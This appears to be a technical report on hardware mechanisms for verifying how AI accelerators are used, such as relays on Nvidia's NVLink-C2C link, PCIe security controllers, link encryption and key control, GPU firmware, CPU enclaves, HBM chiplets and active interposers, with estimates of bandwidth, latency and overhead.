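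AMD does not appear to have announced another data-centre chip that combines CPU and GPU. The later MI355X contains only GPU dies, which AMD said makes modular deployment easier and racks more flexible, according to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU*. In July 2026, AMD launched the MI400 series, also as GPUs (AMD, 2026). The series includes the MI430X, which has 432 GB of HBM4, according to *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026). *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (Amir, 2026) reports that the chip goes on sale in 2027.

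AMD calls the MI430X a "true successor" to the MI300A, according to Wccftech. It serves the same purpose, but it is a GPU without the MI300A's built-in CPU. Discovery, a new supercomputer for Oak Ridge, will use MI430X GPUs with separate AMD CPUs, so there will again be a link between the two processors. Whether a monitor could be placed there will depend largely on whether that link is ordinary PCIe or a faster coherent one.

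## Could a monitoring device be inserted into the coherent link itself?

A separate device could probably sit in NVLink-C2C, but only if Nvidia helped to design it. Researchers needed no help from the accelerator's maker to build controllers that sit on PCIe and pass, change or block an accelerator's traffic. NVLink-C2C connects two separate packages, so there is a gap between them, unlike in AMD's MI300A. But that gap contains only short, closely matched wires with no slot or connector, and a device there would have to follow coherence rules that Nvidia has only partly described.

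### Controllers that already sit on PCIe

An accelerator on a PCIe card plugs into a slot, so the server's owner can unplug it and insert another device between the card and the slot. One such device, a repeater, receives the signal and sends out a clean copy. Another, a switch, also reads the address on each packet (PCIe's unit of data) and forwards the packet to the right device. Both work with an unmodified CPU and accelerator.

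HETEE, a design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Indiana University, builds on such switches. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, wanted to protect a customer's data from the operator of the data centre. A small computer called the security controller configures the switches, which determine whether each accelerator is connected to the host or to the controller. A confidential job runs as follows:

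1. The customer checks signed evidence that the controller is running the expected software, and agrees an encryption key with it.
2. The customer sends encrypted code and data. The host places them in a queue in the controller's memory but cannot read them.
3. The controller disconnects an accelerator from the host and clears it. Wiping the 12 GB main memory of an Nvidia Titan X took 44 milliseconds. Turning the power off and on clears the card most thoroughly but takes minutes.
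4. The controller decrypts the code, runs it using the accelerator's ordinary driver and returns encrypted results.

The 2019 prototype reduced neural-network throughput by about 12% for inference and 10% for training. Zhu, Hou and colleagues reported losses of at most 2.17% and 0.95% on an image-recognition network in the published version, *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2020). They had moved the driver and AI software onto separate small servers, so less code on the controller had to be trusted.

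HETEE takes over the host's job, so it never has to interpret traffic between an unknown host and the accelerator. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the host and puts a controller between it and the accelerator. The controller is built from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The FPGA plugs into the server's PCIe port, and the accelerator connects to the server through it.

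Every PCIe packet starts with a header that gives its type, sender, destination and memory address. The controller compares the header with two tables of rules. The first rejects packets from unauthorised senders. The second determines how the controller handles the rest. The controller decrypts sensitive data such as model weights, checks commands for tampering, and passes interrupts straight through. A small software module on the host encrypts the sensitive data beforehand.

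The same controller worked with five accelerators from three companies without changes to their drivers. On an Nvidia A100 running a language model with 7 billion weights, responses took between 0.05% and 5.67% longer. An earlier, unoptimised version took roughly eight to ten times as long as the final one, mainly because the host and the controller exchanged messages for every small transfer. The final version groups these messages and encrypts data in parallel.

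The overhead was low partly because little data crosses PCIe when a model stays in HBM. Wang and colleagues also limited the GPU's memory so that it had to swap a 3 GB attention cache with the CPU. Swapping cut performance to about 83% with or without the controller, which added less than 2% overhead. By comparison, *SuperOffload* can send tens of gigabytes each way over Grace Hopper's link in every training step.

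HETEE and ccAI protect the user from the machine's owner, while a guarantee processor would check on the owner or user. It would still sit in the same position on the link and share one of their weaknesses. HETEE and ccAI both need a tamper-resistant box around the controller, the accelerator and the wires between them, because an attacker could otherwise read the decrypted traffic.

Wang and colleagues also considered links other than PCIe. Their controller would need a link that sends requests in packet-like units, includes a readable description of each request, and uses an openly published format. NVLink-C2C's cache-line requests are suitable units, but Nvidia does not appear to have published their full format.

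### The wires between Grace and Hopper

*NVLink-C2C*, a 2023 Nvidia conference paper by Wei, Huang and colleagues, describes the link as an "off package" connection that carries 40 gigabits a second per pin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Details Grace Hopper CPU Superchip Design* reports that the CPU and GPU are on the same board. The wires therefore leave one package, cross the module's circuit board and enter the other.

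The link uses single-ended signalling, which sends each stream of bits on one wire. PCIe uses differential signalling, with two wires carrying opposite voltages. The receiver measures the difference between them, so noise that affects both wires cancels out. Using a single wire halves the number of pins, but the receiver has to compare the wire's voltage with a reference, and noise in that reference can turn a 1 into a 0.

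Nvidia's researchers developed ground-referenced signalling to solve this problem. *Ground-Referenced Signaling for Intra-Chip and Short-Reach Chip-to-Chip Interconnects*, by Turner, Poulton and colleagues, describes the method, which uses the chips' common ground, at 0 volts, as the reference. The transmitter charges a tiny capacitor and then discharges it into the wire. Connecting the capacitor one way round produces a small positive voltage for a 1, and the other way produces a negative voltage for a 0. Recharging takes the same current whichever bit comes next, so the power supply stays steadier than in older single-ended designs.

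NVLink-C2C probably uses this method, though Nvidia's published descriptions don't clearly confirm it. Nvidia developed the method for short links between its own chips, and the energy use is similar, at 1.17 picojoules per bit for the test link and 1.3 for NVLink-C2C, according to Evans.

The best evidence on reach comes from that test link. *A 1.17-pJ/b, 25-Gb/s/pin Ground-Referenced Single-Ended Serial Link* (Poulton, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes two neighbouring packages connected by 80 millimetres of wire, 54 on the board and 26 inside the packages. The link ran at 25 gigabits a second per wire, slower than NVLink-C2C, so its length is only a rough guide to the product's reach.

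The wires must also be nearly the same length. In the test link, one clock wire runs beside every eight data wires and carries the signal that sets when the receiver reads them. At 40 gigabits a second, each bit lasts 25 picoseconds, in which a signal travels about 4 millimetres along a circuit board. A detour that added this much length to one data wire would delay its data by a whole bit relative to the clock.

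This precision makes it hard to attach a passive tap, which would read signals without interrupting the wires. A branch in a fast wire reflects part of the signal and corrupts what follows. Turner and colleagues chose a particular layer of the board to shorten the unused stubs left by vertical connections, and a tap would add a new stub to every wire it touched. Because it is passive, a tap also could not block a transfer.

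A relay would avoid the stubs by receiving each signal and sending a new one. It would also allow a longer path, because each half would be a separate short link. But a relay needs its own place on the board. Someone retrofitting a GH200 would have to design a new module, remove both processors from the old one and solder them to the new board with the relay between them.

That person would also need a custom chip. The fast ports on FPGAs generally use differential signals, so the FPGA used in ccAI could not connect directly. Cadence's *40Gbps D2D PHY IP for TSMC 5nm FinFET* advertises a single-ended interface that chip designers can add to their own products and that runs at the same speed as NVLink-C2C. Other companies can therefore build circuits this fast, but those circuits may not work with Nvidia's.

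The relay would also have to start up correctly with both processors. In the test link, the transmitter first sends known patterns of bits, which the receiver uses to correct its voltage and timing. A relay would do something similar on each side, using whatever patterns Nvidia's chips expect. It would have to handle transmission errors as well. Poulton and colleagues measured one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ on the test link. At 450 GB/s, that would be about one error every five minutes in each direction, so the product presumably detects damaged messages and resends them.

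### Keeping up with 3.5 billion cache lines a second

The link's rated speed determines how many wires a relay needs. NVLink-C2C is rated at 450 GB/s, or 3,600 gigabits a second, in each direction, which takes 90 data wires at 40 gigabits a second each. If it has one clock wire for every eight data wires, as the test link does, the total is 102 wires each way. A relay needs the wires for both directions on each of its two sides, or about 400 high-speed contacts, and perhaps as many again for ground.

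If the link carried only 128-byte cache lines, 450 GB/s would be 3.5 billion lines a second in each direction. Message headers take some of the capacity, so the real number is lower. The table compares PCIe with two generations of NVLink-C2C. The Vera Rubin column covers the whole superchip and assumes the same speed per wire as Grace Hopper.

| Each direction | PCIe, 16 fifth-generation lanes | NVLink-C2C, Grace Hopper | NVLink-C2C, Vera Rubin |
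|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Data wires | 32 | At least 90 | At least 180 |
| 128-byte blocks per second | 0.5 billion | 3.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Time per block | 2 nanoseconds | 0.28 nanoseconds | 0.14 nanoseconds |
| Data arriving in 100 nanoseconds | 6.4 KB | 45 KB | 90 KB |

A relay on Grace Hopper whose circuits ran at 1 GHz would have to process three or four cache lines per clock cycle in each direction. Dedicated circuits can do that by working in parallel, but the small general-purpose processor in the flexHEG designs could not examine every line. It also couldn't keep a full record, because storing only an eight-byte address for each line would produce 28 GB/s in each direction, or about 100 terabytes an hour. The relay's circuits would have to count, sample or summarise the traffic and leave the processor to check the results.

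Energy is a smaller problem. At 1.3 picojoules per bit, NVLink-C2C uses about 9 watts at full bandwidth in both directions. A relay replaces one link with two, so it would add roughly 9 watts, plus the power for its own checks. The GH200 itself is rated at 450 to 1,000 watts.

Delay matters more. If a relay holds each message for 100 nanoseconds, then at full speed it has 45 KB, or about 350 cache lines, inside it in each direction. A chip can easily store that much, but the processors at both ends have to wait longer for their replies. Each can have only a limited number of requests outstanding, which limits its speed:

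speed = data requested but not yet received ÷ round-trip time

Suppose that a GPU can have 360 KB of reads outstanding (an invented figure) and that a round trip takes 800 nanoseconds. That is just enough to fill the link at 450 GB/s. A relay that adds 100 nanoseconds each way raises the round trip to 1,000 nanoseconds, and the speed falls to 360 GB/s. The actual loss would depend on how many spare requests Nvidia's chips can keep outstanding. If they have enough, large transfers would lose no speed.

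Small exchanges can't hide the delay this way. In tests by Bagchi and colleagues, the CPU and GPU took turns changing a variable, and each round took about 800 nanoseconds. A round requires at least one message each way, so the same relay would add at least 200 nanoseconds, or 25%. Programs that constantly pass flags between the processors would slow down noticeably, but programs that mostly work from HBM would hardly be affected.

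The electrical part of a relay could take much less than 100 nanoseconds. Cadence advertises a round trip of as little as 5 nanoseconds for its interface. Most of the delay would come from what the relay does with each message. If it has to approve a message before forwarding it, the processors wait for the whole check. Forwarding messages immediately and inspecting copies afterwards would slow the link much less, but the relay could then only report violations, not prevent them. Petrie and colleagues now treat enforcement as optional.

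### Passing on coherence messages

A PCIe relay can usually treat traffic as separate reads and writes. On a coherent link, a delayed or reordered message can make a program compute with old data, even if every message eventually arrives intact.

*A Formally Verified Foundation for Compositional Heterogeneous Coherence* (Zhang, Goens and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose that a CPU program stores a result in the variable "data" and then sets "flag" to 1 to signal that the result is ready. Both variables start at 0, and the GPU's L2 cache has copies of both. Suppose also that, to save time, a relay confirms the CPU's messages before the GPU has received them.

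1. The CPU writes 1 to "data", and its coherence hardware sends a message to invalidate the GPU's copy. The relay confirms the message at once but keeps it for inspection.
2. The CPU takes this to mean that the old copy is gone, so it writes 1 to "flag" and sends a second invalidation.
3. The relay happens to forward the second invalidation first.
4. The GPU program reads "flag", finds no valid copy and fetches the new value, 1.
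5. The program then reads "data", finds the old copy still in L2 and gets 0.

The GPU now has the announcement but not the result. Even a correctly used acquire would not prevent this, because it discards copies in L1 and the old copy is in L2.

The safe alternative is to let only the GPU confirm an invalidation. The CPU's first write then can't finish until the GPU's old copy is gone, however long the relay holds the message. The program gets the right answer but waits for the relay in both directions.

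A relay could also cause a deadlock, in which each part of the machine waits for another. If the relay put everything for the GPU into one queue, a request at the front could block a reply behind it. The GPU might have no room for the request until it finished earlier work, and that work might need the blocked reply. Designers normally give requests and replies separate buffers so that replies can always get through.

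PCIe switches face a similar danger, but the PCIe standard sets out ordering rules that prevent it. Someone adding a relay to NVLink-C2C without Nvidia's help would have to discover the equivalent rules by experiment. Even rare failures would matter, because at 3.5 billion lines a second, a failure that affects one line in a trillion would happen about every five minutes.

A relay could forward messages unchanged or take part in the protocol. Forwarding is simpler and lets the relay observe traffic without keeping a directory of its own. The relay must still preserve any order that the protocol relies on, avoid holding up replies, and pass on address translations and register writes as well as cache lines. Blocking a request is harder, because a processor that never receives a reply may hang. The relay would have to send an error that the processor can handle.

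A participating relay would appear to the CPU as the GPU, and to the GPU as the CPU. It could then keep its own copies of data or withhold permission to write, but it would need to translate correctly between the two sides. Zhang and colleagues call such translating circuits "shims" and prove that a common design for them is safe. In this design, a write that needs permission from the other processors gets it before taking effect locally. An invalidation from outside enters the device's own protocol as if one of the device's cores had sent it.

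The proof is 26,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that each device still follows its own memory-ordering rules when shims connect it to others over a link that allows each cache line either one writer or several readers at a time. The designers of a relay could reuse the framework to prove that their device met the same conditions.

However, the proof doesn't cover NVLink-C2C as it stands. Zhang and colleagues modelled only protocols in which a write becomes visible to all other threads at once, and they note that some of Nvidia's GPU protocols do not guarantee this. They also left deadlock for later work, so a relay that met their conditions would never cause stale reads in the systems they modelled, but it could still freeze the machine.

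Zhang and colleagues' study of Apple's M1 suggests that a manufacturer can get this wrong even within its own chip. The M1's cores normally follow Arm's ordering rules but can switch to the stricter rules of x86 processors. When a core in one mode passed a message to a core in the other, the receiver sometimes read the new flag but the old data, which the two sets of rules together forbid. They don't call it a bug, since Apple doesn't widely advertise the x86 mode.

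Someone building a relay for NVLink-C2C could start from a published protocol. NVIDIA announced that the link would support Arm's CHI protocol and CXL, a coherence standard used with x86 processors. Zhang and colleagues describe Grace Hopper as using CHI, which agrees with what Bagchi and colleagues inferred from their timings. But the builder would also need to know how the link packs messages onto the wires, resends damaged ones and starts up, and a link that supports CHI can still do these things in its own way.

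### What Nvidia offers to other chip makers

Nvidia does share NVLink-C2C with selected companies. It opened the link to makers of semi-custom chips in 2022, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia opens up NVLink for chiplets to take on PCI Express*. In its own announcement of the link's technical details, Nvidia claimed more broadly that "anyone can build custom chiplets" with it. A chiplet is a small die that designers combine with others in one package.

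The current offer, NVLink Fusion, covers both NVLink and NVLink-C2C. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Debuts NVLink Fusion to Power Custom AI Infrastructure at Scale* (2025) reports that Fujitsu and Qualcomm were among the first CPU makers to announce plans to connect their processors to Nvidia's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Extending NVLink to chip-level integration*, NVLink-C2C can run across a circuit board, between chips in one package or over a silicon interposer.

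Slides from an August 2025 talk by NVIDIA (2025) label the CPU in the compute tray of an NVL72-style rack "Vera/Custom", so another company's CPU can replace Nvidia's. A year later, Nvidia promoted the NVLink Fusion programme to companies that design their own accelerators. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA launches NVLink Fusion for custom AI factories*, reports that these accelerators can use NVLink-C2C to connect to Vera or to CPUs from other partners.

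NVIDIA now lists 16 partners, including AWS, Arm, Intel, Fujitsu, Samsung and SiFive, as well as companies such as Marvell and Cadence that help others design chips. Qualcomm is not listed. Alcorn noted in *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* that Intel, AMD and Broadcom were absent at the launch. Intel has since joined.

The licence terms do not appear to be public. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* reports that licensees can get the designs of the ports and the memory protocol that runs over them. xpu.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) infers that every licensed link must have an Nvidia chip at one end. A relay between Grace and Hopper would satisfy that rule, because the link on each side would end at an Nvidia chip. The 2026 offer may be looser, since it seems to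 allow a custom accelerator to use NVLink-C2C with a non-Nvidia CPU.

The Fusion programme shows that Nvidia can provide the port circuits and protocol to another company when it has a commercial reason to. But the programme doesn't give an outside auditor a right to build a relay. Nvidia markets Fusion for CPUs and accelerators and chooses its partners, and no company appears to have announced a monitoring device for the link.

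### A relay or CPU designed with Nvidia

With Nvidia's cooperation, most of the problems of a retrofit would become ordinary engineering problems. Nvidia could leave space for the relay on a new module, supply ports that match its own and share the rules that prevent deadlock. It could also let both processors keep enough requests outstanding to cover the added delay. If the link carried encrypted data, Nvidia could include the relay in the key exchange.

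Nvidia could also stop an owner from removing the relay by using the cryptographic pairing that the flexHEG interim report proposed. The GPU would not start unless the relay proved its identity. A retrofitted relay would have to rely on the enclosure alone, because Grace and Hopper would still accept a direct connection to each other.

A custom CPU would avoid the relay's extra wires and most of its delay. The CPU's designer could put guarantee logic next to the NVLink-C2C port, which carries all traffic between the CPU and the GPU. This resembles HETEE, in which the trusted controller takes the host's place. Wccftech's *NVIDIA & Arm Partner To Bring NVLink Fusion Support On Neoverse Platforms* reports that companies building their own Arm CPUs can use NVLink Fusion to connect them to Nvidia GPUs.

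Logic inside the CPU could also read the page tables and command queues, which a relay would have to reconstruct from physical addresses. It could use them to link a stream of cache lines to the program and array it came from. A dishonest owner could still falsify the page tables, but the logic could compare them with the traffic at the port.

The main disadvantage is that such a CPU is neither small nor separate. The flexHEG designs favour a simple chip that outsiders can audit, while a server CPU has dozens of cores and much proprietary circuitry. A separate guarantee die in the CPU's package would be easier to inspect, as long as the rest of the CPU could reach the port only through that die. Rival states would also have to trust the CPU's maker, which might be difficult if it were a national champion of one of them.

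Even a perfect monitor in this position would miss the NVLink traffic between GPUs and, in GB300, most of the network data from other racks. The GPU would also have to reject ordinary CPUs, or an owner could move the GPU to a module with a standard Grace or Vera. That check would be in Nvidia's silicon, so a guarantee built on a custom CPU would still depend partly on circuits inside the GPU package.

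## If the links are encrypted, could circuits inside the package do the monitoring?

A relay on the coherent link can interpret only traffic it can decrypt. Nvidia first encrypted PCIe, then NVLink, and now says Vera Rubin protects its CPUs, its GPUs and the links between them. A processor still has to decrypt data before computing on it, so circuits inside the package could read data that a relay on the link cannot. But the companies whose chips are being monitored would supply most of those circuits.

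### What Nvidia encrypts in each generation

Nvidia designed confidential computing for cloud customers who don't trust the operator of the machine. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU hides from the operator's software. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against interposers on buses such as PCIe as one of the goals of confidential computing. An interposer here is a device inserted into a connection to read the traffic, so a monitoring relay is physically an interposer.

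On a Hopper GPU attached by PCIe, a confidential job works like this:

1. The GPU starts up. Circuits in the die accept only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
2. The driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which an eavesdropper can read every message without learning the key.
3. The GPU provides signed evidence of its identity, firmware and settings, based on a key fused into the chip. This is attestation, and it lets the customer reject a device that only pretends to be the GPU.
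4. To send a matrix, the CPU encrypts it and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of memory that the GPU may access.
5. The GPU's DMA circuits fetch the ciphertext, decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it. Results return the same way.

Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if anyone changes the ciphertext. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message will not decrypt if resent. A relay could therefore delay or cut off the traffic, but not edit it. It probably couldn't drop just one message either, because the counts would then differ and the next message would fail.

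Confidential mode also removes other information a monitor might use. The baseboard management controller can read only general health data, and the GPU disables its debugging port and performance counters. The flexHEG memo listed performance counters among the compliance processor's inputs.

According to NVIDIA, Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it. Blackwell's NVLink has its own cryptographic circuits that run at or near full speed, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA supports this for up to eight GPUs in servers with B200 or B300 chips and reports that language models answer users at up to 98% of their normal speed.

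These Blackwell servers use x86 CPUs, and it is less clear whether Grace is supported. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's implementation did not yet support Grace CPUs. Four months later, Nertney and Mandakolathur still required an Intel or AMD CPU with the right security features, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also lists CPUs from those two companies. A reply in another forum thread, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, gives the likely reason. Nvidia had fixed Grace's design before Arm finished CCA, which is Arm's equivalent of the Intel and AMD features.

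Two sources do suggest that larger Grace Blackwell systems may support confidential computing. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises the GB300 rack with Nvidia's confidential computing, and a reply in the thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* describes the missing support as specific to the GB10, a small desktop version of Grace Blackwell. But marketing and a one-line reply are weaker evidence than a hardware requirement, and Grace cannot gain CCA through an update. Traffic on the coherent link in GH200, GB200 and GB300 is therefore probably unencrypted.

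Vera Rubin is the first superchip whose links Nvidia clearly claims to encrypt. Nvidia describes a single security domain that spans the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and interconnects, and says NVLink and NVLink-C2C keep performance close to that of unencrypted systems. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Nvidia does not appear to have published how it encrypts NVLink-C2C, who holds the keys, or whether it hides addresses as well as data.

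| | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU over NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper with an x86 CPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell with an x86 CPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or directly on the link | Encrypted, for up to 8 GPUs |
| Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell | No clear support | No clear support |
| Vera Rubin | Protected, according to Nvidia | Protected across 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia |

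Bounce buffers would defeat the purpose of a superchip, which is to give the GPU direct access to CPU memory. The GPU isn't allowed to read the confidential program's memory directly, so everything has to be copied through the shared buffer. To keep direct access, the hardware has to encrypt cache lines as they cross the link. Blackwell can already do something similar over PCIe with a compatible CPU, and Vera Rubin presumably does it on NVLink-C2C.

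A relay that receives only ciphertext can still measure how much data crosses the link and when. It might detect the repeating traffic pattern of a training run that moves tens of gigabytes to the CPU in every step. It could not read a kernel, count operations or determine whether the data came from an approved source.

The machine's owner decides whether to turn on confidential mode. An agreement could require owners to leave it off so that a monitor can read the link, but they would then lose protection for their model weights against thieves with access to the hardware. Developers with valuable models are unlikely to accept that.

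### Whoever holds the keys decides which chips can talk

In Nvidia's scheme, the driver and the GPU's firmware hold the keys to the encrypted link between them, and an outside auditor's device has no part in the key exchange. The PCIe controller in ccAI could decrypt traffic only because its designers also supplied the host software that encrypted it.

The auditor could instead ask for the keys afterwards, but someone would have to store the encrypted traffic until then. A relay on Grace Hopper's link could store only samples or short fingerprints of it.

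Petrie and Aarne propose giving the guarantee processors control of the keys from the start. Suppose accelerator A needs to send data to B and C.

1. The developer declares which accelerators will exchange data and gives the identity of each.
2. A's guarantee processor finds B and C on the list and looks up their public keys. It may ask an outside authority, which can set limits on time or bandwidth, or it may use a table stored locally.
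3. It generates a random session key, loads the key into the circuits that encrypt A's outgoing data, and sends B and C a copy that only they can decrypt.
4. B and C can check that A has approval to send to them. They then load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Accelerator D is on the same network but receives nothing it can use. In this way, the guarantee processors could confine a training run to an approved set of accelerators without reading any of the data. This is a much smaller task than classifying the traffic, and it can be done at any speed the encryption circuits can handle.

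One weakness of the scheme is that A uses the same key for all its recipients, because AI programs often send the same data to many chips at once. An attacker who extracted the key from B could read everything A sends and forge messages from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key that B never receives. Some network switches also add up the numbers passing through them, which they can't do with encrypted data, so these switches would need keys and guarantee processors of their own.

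An authority that controls the keys could also stop a rival's cluster from forming by refusing approval. The local table avoids this, but then the authority no longer learns in advance which clusters developers are building.

For links too fast to encrypt fully, Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding option that only authenticates the data. Sender and receiver share a secret random pattern that determines which blocks carry a genuine signature, while the rest carry a fake one that looks the same. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block will escape detection 99% of the time, but one who alters 500 blocks will escape less than 1% of the time. The data stays unencrypted, which is a drawback for the developer but would let a monitor on the wire read it.

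### What encryption costs

The computation needed for encryption is not a serious obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's arithmetic rate. Grace Hopper's NVLink-C2C has the same rated bandwidth, so the same estimate applies. They assume 75 operations per byte. AES-256 applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round down to 50 in total, and authentication adds half as much again.

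The published calculation for PCIe misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes a second, which is HBM's figure and would give 11%. The stated result of about 0.5% is correct for 128 × 10⁹ bytes a second, the PCIe bandwidth that Petrie and Aarne use elsewhere.

These percentages are more useful as a rough guide to the size and power of a separate encryption circuit than as a prediction of how much a job would slow down. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second only in matrix multiplication, and the circuits that do this can't run AES. Most of the work in this method doesn't depend on the data, so a separate circuit can do it in advance and add very little delay when the data arrives.

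On a coherent link, giving each 128-byte cache line its own full 16-byte authentication tag would increase traffic by an eighth. Designers would probably use one tag for several lines, but the receiver would then have to wait for the last line before it could verify the first.

### The GPU's own control processors

An AI chip already contains small programmable processors that manage it. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the CPU and can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

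Circuits inside the package could observe the GPU better than a monitor placed anywhere else. A control processor there could inspect a kernel after decryption and before the GPU runs it. It could also read data in HBM, whether the data came from the CPU, from another GPU over NVLink or, in GB300, directly from the network. Encryption on the links would not prevent either check. The processor would still be far too slow to follow every memory access, so it would have to check kernels as they load and sample the rest.

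No new hardware is needed, but Nvidia would have to write the firmware or at least sign it, because the GPU rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes to be among the fastest to deploy, but don't say how many years they would take. One version would make the GPU stop unless it regularly received a new licence. A regulator could require evidence that earlier use had followed the rules before issuing each licence.

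The signature check can also fail. An attacker can replace the firmware and briefly disturb the chip's supply voltage during the check, which may cause an unprotected device to accept the forgery. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading many small security blocks across the accelerator die, each of which checks the licence, so that disabling one would achieve little. This would make the blocks much harder to remove, but they require a new die and only control whether the chip may run, without observing what it computes.

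A control processor of this kind is part of the accelerator, not a separate processor in the flexHEG sense. Its design is largely proprietary, so auditors would find it hard to confirm that its signed firmware does what Nvidia says. A dedicated block with a published design on the same die would be easier to audit, but auditors would still have to verify that the rest of the die couldn't bypass it or feed it false data.

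### A trusted environment on the CPU

A monitor could also be a program on the CPU, running in the hardware-protected environment that confidential computing provides. Petrie and Aarne describe similar work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY's design, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. A session key then signs all the code and data that the program loads for training. An auditor who receives the full log can check that the signatures match.

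Like guarantee logic in a custom CPU, this program could trace each transfer to its source array, and also identify the kernel and the training script. It could log network transfers that bypass the CPU, as long as the software that sets them up runs inside the protected environment.

The log would be large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that describing each kernel takes 1 KB. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB of log every second. The matrix multiplication in the earlier example takes about 9 milliseconds, so a GPU running such kernels continuously would produce about 11 times as much log as they assume. Each machine could store its own part of the log, but checking a claim about the whole run would require combining the parts.

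The main weakness is that a developer can run other software without the monitor. Signed logs cover only the sessions the developer chose to record. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre's capacity to answer users when all of it is training one model. Signed logs would help expose this only if they had to account for every accelerator's time, including idle periods.

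Third parties can write this software now for suitable x86 machines, so this is the quickest of the four positions to try. Grace probably lacks the hardware support it needs, but Vera may provide it. However, the monitor would share the CPU with the developer's programs, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's system is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its own chips, but not against a state.

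### Logic underneath the memory

Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that an HBM stack has layers of memory on top of a base die, which connects them to the processor. All data the GPU reads from or writes to HBM passes through this die. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting an open-source guarantee chiplet under the stack, where it could monitor memory traffic, take snapshots and recompute random parts of the work. The monitoring would not depend on trusting the main accelerator die, and an attacker would have to get underneath a stack of fragile memory to reach the chiplet.

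Take the same multiplication of two matrices with 16,384 rows. To check one number in the result, the chiplet needs one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, about 64 KB in all, and has to perform some 33,000 operations. If a fraction p of the results is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false result is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this formula for spot checks on recorded network traffic. With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching a job in which 0.1% of the results are false is 96%. For the matrix job, those checks take about 105 million operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the full multiplication. The reads are a larger burden, at about 210 MB, or a fifth of the two input matrices, if the checks share no data. The chiplet would also have to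 allow for small rounding differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result.

Chiplets that monitor memory traffic would miss reads that the GPU serves from its caches. The processor may also spread each array over all the stacks, as AMD's MI300A does in 4 KB pieces, so the chiplets would have to combine their data to check even one row. An accelerator could also encrypt data before writing it to HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt GPU memory but don't say whether the contents of HBM are ciphertext. If they are, the chiplet needs those keys and loses most of its independence from the main die.

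Petrie and Aarne note that current HBM has little or no programmable logic, although Samsung and SK Hynix are developing versions that can compute. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* describes base dies to which an accelerator's designer can add its own circuits, in close cooperation with the memory vendor. These dies could make room for guarantee logic, but the designer might use the space for its own memory controller instead. For an auditor, the best option would be a standard base die from the memory makers with an open guarantee block, since the same part could be used in accelerators from several companies.

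### A chiplet or interposer between the dies

The silicon interposer under a package's chiplets can be passive, with only wires, or active, with circuits as well. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, propose using an active interposer to police untrusted chiplets. A trusted factory makes the interposer with an older, cheaper process. The fast chiplets can come from anywhere, and even if they contain malicious circuits, they can communicate only through the interposer.

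In their design, a monitor stands in front of each shared memory and handles a request in these steps:

1. The port under the chiplet adds a fixed identity to the request. The chiplet cannot change it, so it can't pose as another chiplet.
2. The monitor compares the identity, the address and the type of access with a list of rules. It refuses anything that no rule allows.
3. For a write, it can also check the value, for example to stop a core from copying a secret key into shared memory.
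4. If the request passes, it goes on to the memory. Otherwise the monitor drops it, sends the core an error and alerts a trusted management processor in the interposer.

Address checks add no delay, and a write takes one extra clock cycle when a rule restricts its value. In one simulation, the monitor blocked a core's request for an address outside the two small memory regions the core was allowed to access.

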